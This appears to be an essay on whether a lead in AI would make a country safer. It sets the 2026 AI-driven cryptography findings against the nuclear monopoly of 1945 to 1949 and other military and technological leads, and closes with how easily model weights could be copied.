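The second advance was in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret and proves that a website is genuine. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and were withholding their methods. Newer standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses.

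Whoever knows the weaknesses can protect their own systems first. They might also be able to read other people's messages or impersonate websites, depending on which algorithms are weak and what resources an attack needs, neither of which is public. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian 2026) collects experts' guesses. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and was briefed, advises people to assume that both of the main methods used on the web are affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the National Security Agency (NSA), thinks people are reading too much into the warnings. The NSA and two other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

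Soghoian also asks whether the NSA, which both breaks codes and protects American ones, already knew. If it did, the companies' discovery may have deprived the United States of an advantage, because the whole world is now replacing the weak algorithms. The technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery "new" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*), but he may not know everything the NSA knows.

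How long the advantage lasts depends on whether other countries find the weaknesses before the internet has moved to the newer standards. The discovery dates are secret, but a source told Reuters that Anthropic had paused its cryptography research in October, so October is a reasonable guess. If a Chinese model could find the weaknesses as soon as it was as capable as the American ones were then, the dates would be:

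| Chinese models' lag | Possible rediscovery |
|---|---|
| 3 months | January 2027 |
| 6 months | April 2027 |
| 9 months | July 2027 |

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one widely used kind of certificate key on 15 March, and Cloudflare has moved its target from 2029 to 2027, as BagheeraAltered (2026) notes in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*. Much of this work would be finished before China knew how to attack if the lag were nine months, but hardly any would be if it were three. Rediscovery may come sooner than the table suggests, because two companies found the weaknesses separately and their existence is now public knowledge.

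Switching also protects only new messages. If the weaknesses let an attacker recover the keys to old ones, a country that had stored a rival's encrypted traffic could go on reading it for years. That would help its spies a great deal but fall far short of giving it dominance.

The American government has tried to keep this part of its lead by slowing its own companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to the Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The NSA is also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first. So Washington can get leading companies to hold back from dangerous research when it considers the matter serious enough, which is one requirement for using a lead for safety.

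But one of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If Chinese researchers carried on at full speed, the American lead in this one field would have shrunk to about a month. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and he expects foreign companies to do the research that Americans can't.

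Other governments have so far responded by protecting themselves. Claessens (2026) reports in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* that the European Commission shares the American concern and that German authorities may shorten their deadlines for switching. Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. But officials elsewhere in Europe fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies to tell them whether their systems are secure, Clark and Roussi (2026) report in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus*.

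A government that fears this American advantage can remove most of it by changing its own software, which is much cheaper and safer than attacking a data centre. It would have no such easy defence against an AI that learned to find its submarines, because building quieter ones takes many years. Its leaders would meanwhile have to decide whether it was safe to wait.

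## What the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 shows

For four years after July 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. No country has had as complete a lead in AI. Both supporters and critics of an American AI lead cite those years as evidence.

Three months before the first atomic test, General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that if the United States stayed ahead in atomic weapons, its future would be "much safer" and world peace more likely. Some of his scientists thought that the lead would soon end and might put American cities in danger.

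### The warnings of 1945

James Franck and six other scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory sent the government a secret report in June 1945. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) considered several ways of staying safely ahead and predicted that all of them would fail. Secrecy would not last, because foreign physicists already knew the basic facts and Soviet scientists could retrace the American work within a few years. Buying up the world's uranium would not work, because a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have some. American industry could build more and better bombs than anyone else, but a large stock would not protect American cities from a surprise attack. An enemy who feared being "outnumbered and outgunned" might be more tempted to strike first.

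The Franck Report of June 1945 predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States first showed that it had the bomb. It estimated that other countries would then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. The report therefore advised against using the bomb on Japan without warning. It suggested setting one off in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations, and offering to give the weapon up if other countries agreed to a system of control.

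The scientists also advised that if the government thought such an agreement was hopeless, it should hide the bomb for as long as possible. Rivals who weren't sure that it worked would hurry less, and the United States could use the next five or six years to build a large stockpile. An AI company that keeps its best model private may get some of the same benefit. But Franck and his colleagues recognized that enough information might leak to start the race anyway, and that other countries would distrust a government they caught working in secret.

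Truman used the bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that two weeks later Stalin signed a decree that turned a small Soviet project into a crash programme.

In July 1945, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wanted to explore using the American head start as leverage for political change in the Soviet Union. By September he had given up on this idea. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, argued that Soviet leaders would resent a demand for such change so much that an agreement would become less likely.

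Secretary of War Henry Stimson thought it mattered less whether the Soviet Union took four years or twenty to build a bomb than whether it would be a willing partner once it had one. He warned that if American diplomats kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviet government would grow more suspicious and work harder on its own bomb. Any later agreement would then be harder to reach and less likely to hold.

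Stimson wanted the United States to consult Britain and then approach Moscow directly. It would offer to stop making and improving atomic bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It might also lock away the bombs it had if all three countries agreed not to use one without the others' consent. He admitted that this was a gamble on Soviet good faith and could help the Soviet Union get a bomb slightly sooner.

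Patterson agreed completely with Stimson in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. But Secretary of State James Byrnes took the opposite view, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. Byrnes hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with at a meeting of foreign ministers in London that September. According to Holloway, it instead led Soviet diplomats to take a harder line than before, because Stalin was afraid of looking weak.

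### How long the lead lasted

Most American forecasters expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. Gordin collected many of their predictions in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and Steury (2005) traced those of the intelligence agencies in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | About 1948 or 1949 |
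| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| General Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if it worked in complete secrecy |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | About the end of 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| US intelligence | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
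| US intelligence | July 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. In the 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, American analysts had called a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 only "remotely possible". According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts repeated their forecast of 1953 three weeks after the Soviet test and three days before Truman announced it.

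Espionage is part of the explanation. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, had been passing secrets to Soviet intelligence since 1941, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one the United States dropped on Nagasaki. In November 1950, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission said that Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union one to two years, according to a newspaper report headlined *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. If he was right, the monopoly would have lasted until 1950 or 1951 without the theft, which shortened it by between a fifth and a third.

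Even two years would account for only about half of the error in the 1953 estimate. Steury attributes much of the rest to misplaced confidence about uranium. Gordin writes that a trust set up under Groves controlled 97% of the world's known supply. The best American-controlled ore was at least half uranium, while Soviet engineers often had to use ore with 1% or 2%. Analysts based their estimates of Soviet reserves on pre-war geological surveys and concluded that the Soviet Union couldn't make a bomb quickly.

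The analysts had evidence to the contrary. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no known use except in making uranium metal, and 30 tons could have produced 60 tons of uranium. The analysts noted that known Soviet uranium reserves could not support such a programme, and they gave the reserve figures more weight than the calcium report. But Soviet prospectors had found usable deposits in the Urals.

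The shortage of good ore slowed the Soviet project, which missed its own target date by twenty months. So the American hold on uranium delayed the Soviet bomb, but the people relying on it misjudged by how long. American officials could make the same mistake about chips if they estimate Chinese progress from how many chips they expect China to have.

The forecasters with the most secret information tended to predict the longest monopoly. Groves knew better than anyone how much industry a bomb required, and he thought a country in ruins could not build one. According to Gordin, Groves did not account for Stalin's ability to force an impoverished population to put the bomb first.

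### How much power the bomb gave

At first the United States had very little to threaten anyone with. When Japan surrendered, it had no real atomic stockpile, according to American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence Strategic bombing*. Declassified American figures show how slowly the stockpile then grew:

| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
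| 1949 | 170 |

Even these numbers overstate what the United States could have used. The historian David Rosenberg found that until mid-1948 the bombs were stored in pieces. Assembling one took 39 men more than two days, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. In 1949 a US military committee concluded that bombing seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but would not defeat the country and might make its people more determined to fight.

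Stalin did not give way to the American monopoly. Between 1945 and 1948, communist governments loyal to Moscow took full control of most of Eastern Europe. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut off the roads and railways to West Berlin, although it had no atomic bomb and the United States had dozens. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, but they were not the kind that could carry atomic weapons. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, after American and British aircraft had supplied the city for almost a year.

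The bomb still made a difference. Stalin never ordered his forces to shoot down the supply planes, and he avoided anything that might start a general war. Holloway concludes that the bomb made the Soviet government more cautious about fighting but also less willing to compromise, since any concession might look like weakness. The bomb also gave the United States the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe. The monopoly therefore helped protect countries already on the American side, but it did not let Washington dictate to the Soviet Union.

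The United States also never tried very hard to use its monopoly to coerce the Soviet Union. In *Making Grand Strategy*, Trachtenberg (1999) writes that the US government had no intention of risking war to free Eastern Europe. A country with a decisive lead in AI could likewise impose safety rules on a rival only if it were willing to carry out its threats.

### The offer of international control

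If the leader was going to use its time to make the bomb safer, the way to do it was through an agreement. Truman chose to work through the United Nations and not to approach Moscow directly as Stimson had advised. In March 1946 a group under Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who later ran the Atomic Energy Commission, produced a plan. They thought that inspection alone could not prevent cheating, because a country could use the same materials and plants for electricity or for bombs. So they proposed that:

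1. an international authority would take over the world's uranium mines and all the plants that could make bomb material
2. countries would keep only the harmless work, such as making radioactive materials for medicine
3. the authority would spread its plants around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have clear warning and plants of their own to respond with
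4. the United States would hand over its knowledge in stages, and eventually its bombs.

Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch made it stricter. Under the Baruch Plan of June 1946, countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to protect itself. The United States would keep its bombs until the system of control was working.

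Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. The only country with bombs would therefore give them up before anyone had agreed how to check on the others. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none in December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

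Barton Bernstein, a historian of the period, argued that neither government would take the risks that the other needed it to take. The terms of the two governments' proposals support him. If the Baruch Plan had collapsed halfway through, the United States would still have had its bombs, or at least the people who knew how to build them. The Soviet Union would have opened its territory, given up its mines and lost years of work on its own bomb. Gromyko's proposal would have put all the risk on the United States.

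In a 2008 book, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko put more weight on spying. A clerk at the Soviet embassy in Canada defected in September 1945 with proof that Soviet agents had stolen atomic secrets. The story became public in February 1946, a few weeks before Truman appointed Baruch, which made sharing anything with Moscow much harder to defend.

Other historians doubt any American offer would have worked, because they think Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the United States did. The dates support this view. His crash programme began three weeks before Stimson wrote his memorandum, and in 1946, the year of the talks, his government set a target date of about January 1948 for its first bomb. But the United States was also making bombs during the talks, and it tested two in the Pacific within weeks of Baruch's speech. The United States never made the offer to stop that Stimson had proposed,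 so nobody knows how Stalin would have answered it.

### Why Washington did not attack first

In the 1940s the talk of attacking came from the country with the lead, whereas the usual fear about an AI lead is that the country behind will attack. American officials knew that the monopoly would end, and some wanted to use it before it did. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should be ready to threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control.

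*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) shows how far such ideas reached inside the government. In 1947 a board that had studied the Pacific tests concluded that the only effective defence against atomic attack was offensive, and that the United States had to be ready to strike first. The country's top military officers sent the board's report to the White House and marked the relevant paragraphs for Truman. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force removed him from his post.

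Truman rejected preventive war. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs. Many Americans also thought it wrong to strike first, so advocates often made their case cautiously.

But the United States was also too weak to be confident of winning. Its plans assumed that the Soviet army would overrun much of Western Europe and that the United States would have to fight its way back, as it had in the Second World War. The intelligence failure may also have helped to keep the peace. Officials who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 had no reason to decide in 1948 or 1949 whether to use it, and by the time they learned of their mistake, the monopoly was over.

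The temptation to wage preventive war did not end with the monopoly, because the United States still had far more bombs. By the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had produced only enough plutonium for its third bomb. Marc Trachtenberg titled an article about these years "A 'Wasting Asset'", meaning an advantage that loses value every year and so tempts its owner to use it. According to a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians, he holds that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars believe.

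Trachtenberg's main evidence is American strategy after the Soviet test. In April 1950 officials finished a secret paper called NSC-68. Trachtenberg points out that its stated aim was to push Soviet power back, although historians often describe it as a plan for containment. NSC-68 called for the United States to become so strong that the Soviet Union would retreat without a fight. The build-up took two years, however, and by then Truman was about to leave office. Eisenhower's government considered an aggressive policy but had settled on a defensive one by the end of 1954. On this account, timing was a large part of the reason for American restraint, though principle also played some part.

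### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test also changed how the United States treated the next weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a far larger explosion. Los Alamos had been studying it since the war without finding a design that worked. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested asking all countries to pledge not to build the weapon, since other countries could detect a test.

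When Truman met the officials who were reviewing whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, he asked whether the Soviet Union could build one. They said it could, and he decided within minutes to go ahead. He announced the decision on 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs signed his confession. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), it is unclear how much the Fuchs case affected that decision, but it did influence a further order from Truman soon afterwards. Fuchs had attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in 1946, and officials feared that he had given the idea away, though most of what he heard there concerned a design that didn't work.

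The American lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter than the earlier lead in atomic bombs. The United States tested a full hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type nine months later and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, so the lead lasted three years at most. The first American device was far too big for a bomber, and the United States did not test a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry until the spring of 1954. Measured from then, the lead was less than two years.

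The United States and the Soviet Union both ended up with bombs that could destroy a large city, and neither gained a lasting advantage from being early. American military spending roughly tripled between 1950 and 1953, though the Korean War caused much of the increase.

### What each side can take from this

Supporters of a lead can say that the United States held a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years without using it to conquer anyone and without being attacked. It also built bombs slowly at first, adding about 20 a year between 1946 and 1948, compared with about 250 a year between 1949 and 1953, when it had a nuclear rival. Supporters would expect this, since a country with a clear lead feels less need to rush.

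Some of that slowness was accidental. Scientists left Los Alamos after the war, and one of the reactors that made plutonium had to shut down because its core was swelling. The stockpile began to grow quickly in 1948, before the Soviet test, as designs improved and the Berlin crisis got worse. Still, Truman did not order a hydrogen bomb until the monopoly was over. This is probably the best historical evidence that a clear lead can make a government less hurried.

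The Soviet Union did not attack the United States during these years, but it had no atomic bombs and hardly any way of reaching American factories, so Stalin could not have carried out a preventive attack even if he had wanted to. The Franck Report was right about how long the lead would last, but the lack of an attack is a poor test of its warning that a frightened rival might strike first. China could do far more damage to American data centres than Stalin could have done to Los Alamos.

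Stalin could not attack, so he spied and worked to build his own bomb as fast as he could, as the critics would expect of a rival in that position. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that some spies may have helped him because they feared what the United States would do with a monopoly. If so, the American lead gave people inside the project a reason to leak.

The critics have an even stronger case about how the United States used its time. The talks on international control had in effect failed by the end of 1946, with about two thirds of the monopoly still to come. The United States made no comparable offer in the remaining 32 months. Officials thought they had until 1953, and they used the lead mainly to reassure allies and plan for war. Four years was enough time to reach an agreement, but it did not make either government more willing to accept one.

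### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

*Notes on Dark Sun*, a forum post about a history of the hydrogen bomb, lists similarities between the nuclear and AI races, though the differences matter at least as much. Both races involve two hostile great powers, a technology with civilian and military uses, secrets that leak from the leading laboratories, and a shortage of computing power.

A bomb does not help to design a better bomb, so the American nuclear lead could only shrink as the Soviet Union learned. An AI lead could grow if the leader's systems speed up its research. The short duration of the nuclear monopoly is good evidence about leads that depend on secrets and materials, but much weaker evidence about leads that compound.

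The United States also didn't need extra time to keep its bombs from acting against it. Accidents were a real danger, but engineers understood what a bomb would do when it went off. Developers don't understand their most capable AI systems that well. After 1945, the time that mattered was time for diplomacy. The case for an AI lead is mostly about time for research, which a country can do without its rival's consent. The failure of the Baruch Plan therefore doesn't show that a lead in AI would be wasted.

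The nuclear monopoly also had a clear end. American aircraft picked up fallout from the Soviet test within days, and Truman announced the explosion less than a month after it happened. AI has no such threshold. Chinese companies already sell models only months behind the American ones, and a laboratory that overtook its rivals in secret would leave no airborne trace to detect. Gordin notes that people who tried to predict the Soviet bomb knew what they were predicting, but still often meant different things by "having the bomb", from a working reactor to a stockpile, whereas artificial general intelligence doesn't even have an agreed definition.

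Controls on materials might work better for AI than they did for nuclear weapons. Uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it, and a few bombs are enough to threaten any country. Advanced chips come from a small number of extremely complicated factories, and a country needs huge quantities of them to train and run AI.

In 1945 the American government also owned the whole bomb programme, including the laboratories, the plants and the stockpile, so Stimson could propose to stop work and lock the existing bombs away. Private companies build American AI, and their shareholders expect a profit. A president who wanted to offer China a halt would first have to impose one on several competing firms, and could hardly lock away models that much of the economy already relies on.

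## What other military and technological leads show

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is limited evidence, because the bomb was an unusual weapon and the monopoly lasted only four years. Britain led in dreadnought battleships from 1906, and the United States later led in missiles with several warheads, stealth aircraft, guided weapons and computers. Some of these leads lasted decades and others only a few years. No rival attacked the leader to end any of them, but the leaders rarely used their time ahead to show restraint.

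### HMS Dreadnought

In 1906 the British navy launched HMS Dreadnought, which had ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four. It made older battleships much less valuable, and Britain owned more of those than anyone. According to The National Interest's *This One Battleship Changed Naval Warfare Forever*, Britain had been 25 first-class battleships ahead of other navies, but was only one ahead in the new class. The International Encyclopedia of the First World War (2016) notes that people at the time and historians since have criticised Admiral John Fisher, who championed the design, for throwing away Britain's earlier advantage.

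If Fisher had waited, another navy would probably have made the old British fleet obsolete instead. Japan and the United States had thought of a ship with only big guns before Britain did, as the political scientist Robert Farley pointed out in a debate carried on in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). Japan started building one in 1905 but ran short of 12-inch barrels, and the United States started its own in December 1906, according to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*.

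An AI leader could also weaken its own lead. If an American laboratory found a way to train frontier models with far fewer chips, and the method leaked, the American advantage in data centres would matter less.

Germany launched its first four dreadnoughts in 1908. By the end of 1909 it had launched seven and Britain eight, according to yearly figures on the History Learning Site, which list battlecruisers separately. Britain then built faster, and by 1914 it had 29 dreadnoughts while Germany had 17.

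Britain slowed its naval shipbuilding while it felt safe. A Liberal government that wanted to save money ordered only two or three big ships a year, and in 1907 it suggested talks on limiting naval arms, which Germany refused to discuss. Then in 1909 the navy feared Germany was secretly building faster than it had announced. The fear was exaggerated, but Parliament paid for eight big ships that year.

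In the naval race between Britain and Germany, the talk of striking first came from Britain, the leader. Fisher suggested to King Edward VII that Britain destroy the German fleet in harbour before it grew too strong, and the king thought he was mad. Germany did not attack the British fleet to stop Britain from pulling ahead. By 1912 it was putting its extra money into its army instead of its navy, so it had more or less given up the race, like the follower in the economists' patent models. The two countries still went to war in 1914. The naval race had helped to make them enemies, though it didn't cause the war by itself.

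### Missiles with several warheads

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union began building missile defences around Moscow. The United States was already working on the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), which lets one missile send several nuclear warheads to different targets, and the Soviet defences became a main argument for it. The United States first tested it on 16 August 1968. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes how President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger then passed up a chance to seek a ban on MIRVs.

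MIRVs give an advantage to whoever strikes first. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one enemy missile in its silo. If each of its missiles carries one warhead, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one, but a single missile carrying eight warheads can destroy four.

In 1969 Gerard Smith, who led the American arms negotiators, proposed that both sides stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no missile defences. The timing mattered. Satellites or radar could detect test flights, but nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a finished missile carried. Once either side had tested enough, checking a ban would require inspectors at missile bases, which Moscow would not accept. Smith's agency also warned that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles. With 400 of them, that would come to

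400 × 8 = 3,200 warheads

or about three for every American land-based missile.

Nixon wanted to extend the American lead in technology and did not let Smith make the offer. Congress still wanted a ban, so in 1970 the White House proposed one that it expected Moscow to reject. The proposal would have banned testing but not production, and it required inspections on Soviet soil. The United States had already been testing for almost two years. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production that left it free to test.

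The arms agreement of 1972 therefore set no limit on MIRVs. Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last for the five years of the agreement. But the Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974, four years after the United States, and then added about 500 warheads a year. According to an official Department of Defense history, a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have destroyed the best American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Soviet records that came to light later suggest that the missiles were less accurate than American officials feared.

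Kissinger told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970, according to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009). By then, a 1972 treaty had restricted missile defences, removing the original excuse for MIRVs, but the arms race "didn't skip a beat", as Arms Control Wonk (2016) put it.

As with Stimson's plan of 1945, nobody knows whether Moscow would have agreed, because Washington never made the offer. Still, the United States would have given up little by making it. Its own experts expected the lead to disappear within a decade, and it disappeared sooner.

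### Stealth and guided weapons

Stealth aircraft reflect so little radar energy that air defences can detect them only at short range. The United States had the F-117 in service in the 1980s and used it with great success against Iraq in 1991. No rival had a stealth fighter in service until China introduced the J-20 in 2017.

The US lead in stealth lasted more than thirty years even though much of the science was public. A Soviet physicist explained how to reduce radar reflections in a journal article in 1962. Serbia shot down an F-117 in 1999, and Russia and China studied the wreckage. Yet in 2019 The Diplomat still described the United States as unrivalled in stealth.

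China has caught up in numbers since then. *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters* (Balestrieri, 2026) compares China's fleet of about 500 J-20s with the 187 F-22s that the United States built. The F-22 is the best American fighter of that generation, but the comparison leaves out several hundred American F-35s. Frank Kendall, who ran the US Air Force until January 2025, thinks American technology is still more sophisticated in general but calls the newest Chinese aircraft "very capable" (Altman, 2026, *How China’s Stealth Technology Stacks Up*). Kendall helped to start the American programmes that compete with those aircraft, so he isn't a neutral judge.

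The American lead in guided weapons was shorter. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, described a long and well-funded Chinese effort to offset American military technology. China can threaten a $13 billion aircraft carrier with missiles that cost around $1 million each, so it could fire thousands for the price of the ship. A follower can sometimes cancel a lead this way without matching the leader's technology.

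The United States, too, relaxed while it was ahead. It had once planned to buy 750 F-22s, but in 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates stopped production at 187. He said China was projected to have no comparable aircraft by 2020, but China's J-20 flew less than two years later. The United States also used its advantage to fight weaker countries, including Serbia in 1999 and Iraq in 2003. Over those three decades, the lead made American governments more willing to save money on new fighters, but it did not make them more cautious about going to war.

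### Computers in the Cold War

From about 1950, Western countries jointly restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. In one case, Time reported, the US government blocked the sale of a $13 million computer to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union responded by copying American designs. Its most widely used large computers followed IBM designs, and most of its microprocessors were modelled on American ones.

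The Soviet Union did not close its computing gap with the United States by copying American technology. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared when each country first delivered equivalent products, and found the United States at least three years ahead in computer memory and more than ten years ahead in fast magnetic storage. Soviet copies of American microprocessors came out four to seven years after the originals. The CIA expected the American lead to grow slightly over the rest of the 1980s.

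A lag of a few years meant a large gap in ability because computers were improving so fast. If chips double in capacity every two years, a country seven years behind has chips about an eleventh as good:

2^(7 ÷ 2) ≈ 11

A memory factory in Yerevan, then in the Soviet Union, shows why buying or stealing technology didn't help the Soviets more. A Japanese company built the factory, supplied extensive documentation and handed it over in December 1976. The company had stopped making that kind of memory itself that year. At full capacity, the factory should have made 180 million bits of memory in its first 18 months, but it made fewer than eight million, less than 5%, because Soviet metals weren't pure enough.

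The American lead in chipmaking also reinforced itself, because companies that made more chips learned faster which manufacturing steps spoiled them. Western and Japanese companies sold more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet production was a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

It is hard to say how much of this the export controls caused. The CIA put much of the blame on central planning, secrecy between Soviet institutes, and officials who feared that computers would help dissidents. Cappiello (2010), in a history thesis on the controls, concludes that the policies of both sides widened the gap far more than anyone expected. China has fewer of these handicaps, so the Soviet failure is only modest evidence that chip controls will hold China back for decades.

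The Soviet Union never attacked Western computer firms, and the United States never slowed down to let its rules or precautions catch up. But the CIA did sabotage the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. After France passed on a list of the technology that Soviet spies wanted, the CIA let the spies obtain faulty chips and designs.

### Five leads compared

| Lead | How long it lasted | What ended it | Did the rival attack? | Did the leader hold back? |
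|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bombs, 1945 | 4 years | A Soviet bomb, helped by spying | No | Built few bombs at first, and offered international control on terms that Moscow refused |
| British dreadnoughts, 1906 | About 2 years alone, but ahead in numbers until 1914 | German shipbuilding ended the monopoly | No | Yes, until a scare in 1909 |
| American MIRVs, 1970 | 4 years | Soviet MIRVs | No | No |
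| American stealth aircraft, 1980s | More than 30 years | The Chinese J-20, though American aircraft may still be better | No | Built fewer F-22s than planned, to save money |
| Western computers, from about 1950 | Until the Soviet Union collapsed | The rival's collapse | No | No |

Three of these leaders slowed down for a time, which supports the claim that a country with a clear lead feels less hurried. But Britain in 1906 and the United States in 2009 were mainly trying to save money, and Britain sped up again as soon as its rival alarmed it. An AI leader that slowed down in the same way might spend less on research without spending more on safety.

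The threats in these cases also came mostly from the leading country. Fisher wanted to sink the German fleet, some American officials wanted to fight the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the CIA sabotaged Soviet technology. The proposal to consider bombing Chinese data centres suggests that a country with a long lead in AI may also be tempted to attack or sabotage the country behind it.

### Why some leads last

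Germany matched the dreadnought quickly, while China took decades to build a stealth fighter. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue that this is because weapons have become so much more complex over the past 150 years that copying them no longer saves much time or money. An imitator needs laboratories, test sites and experienced staff almost as good as the leader's before it can use what it has stolen. A flaw of a tenth of a millimetre can make a jet engine stall.

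Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people learn it from experience and never write it down. In The Washington Post's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?*, the Gillis give the example of Fogbank, a secret material in American nuclear warheads. When the United States needed more in the 1990s, the people who had made it had left without recording how. The country took more than a decade and spent $69 million to reproduce its own material.

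The Gillis think stealing technology helps most when the thief can almost build it already and lacks only one or two things, because the last steps are the most expensive. Engineers on the F-117 estimated that the final 10% of the work took 40% of the money.

Farley objected that the comparison was unfair, since Dreadnought combined existing technologies while stealth required new research. The Gillis answered that the battleship's turbines and gun controls were new for their time, and that the F-22 also built on earlier aircraft. Their reply is fair, but comparing two weapons can't separate the effect of complexity from that of other changes between 1906 and 2017. China's progress since 2019 fits their theory reasonably well, because they said imitation would be slow, not impossible. Chinese engines used to explode in ground tests, and the Pentagon still expects only gradual improvement,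 according to FlightGlobal.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) argues that a military innovation spreads slowly if it costs a lot or if armed forces have to reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require such reorganisation, and the Soviet Union tried for decades to master them and failed. Technologies with civilian customers spread faster than purely military ones such as stealth, because companies everywhere have a reason to develop them.

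Horowitz also shows that inventors can lose to better organisers. Britain had the first aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a way to spot targets for battleships. Japan and the United States, which had invested less in battleships, used carriers as mobile airfields that could attack on their own. In the mid-19th century every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and direct armies quickly.

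### Which of these AI resembles

A trained AI model is far easier to copy than any of these weapons. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the whole file is a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, copying it takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds

which is a little over two hours. Chinese hackers have reportedly taken more than 50 terabytes of data about American stealth fighters, radars, missiles and engines, and China still needed many years to build good ones. A single terabyte of weights would give them a finished model.

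The Gillis' argument about tacit knowledge doesn't apply to a trained model. In War on the Rocks, they quote Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." But everything a model has learned is written down in its weights. Its developers' knowledge of how to train the next model is partly tacit, but that protection is getting weaker as AI agents do more of the research and record more of it in code and logs. A thief could also use a stolen model to help develop its successor.

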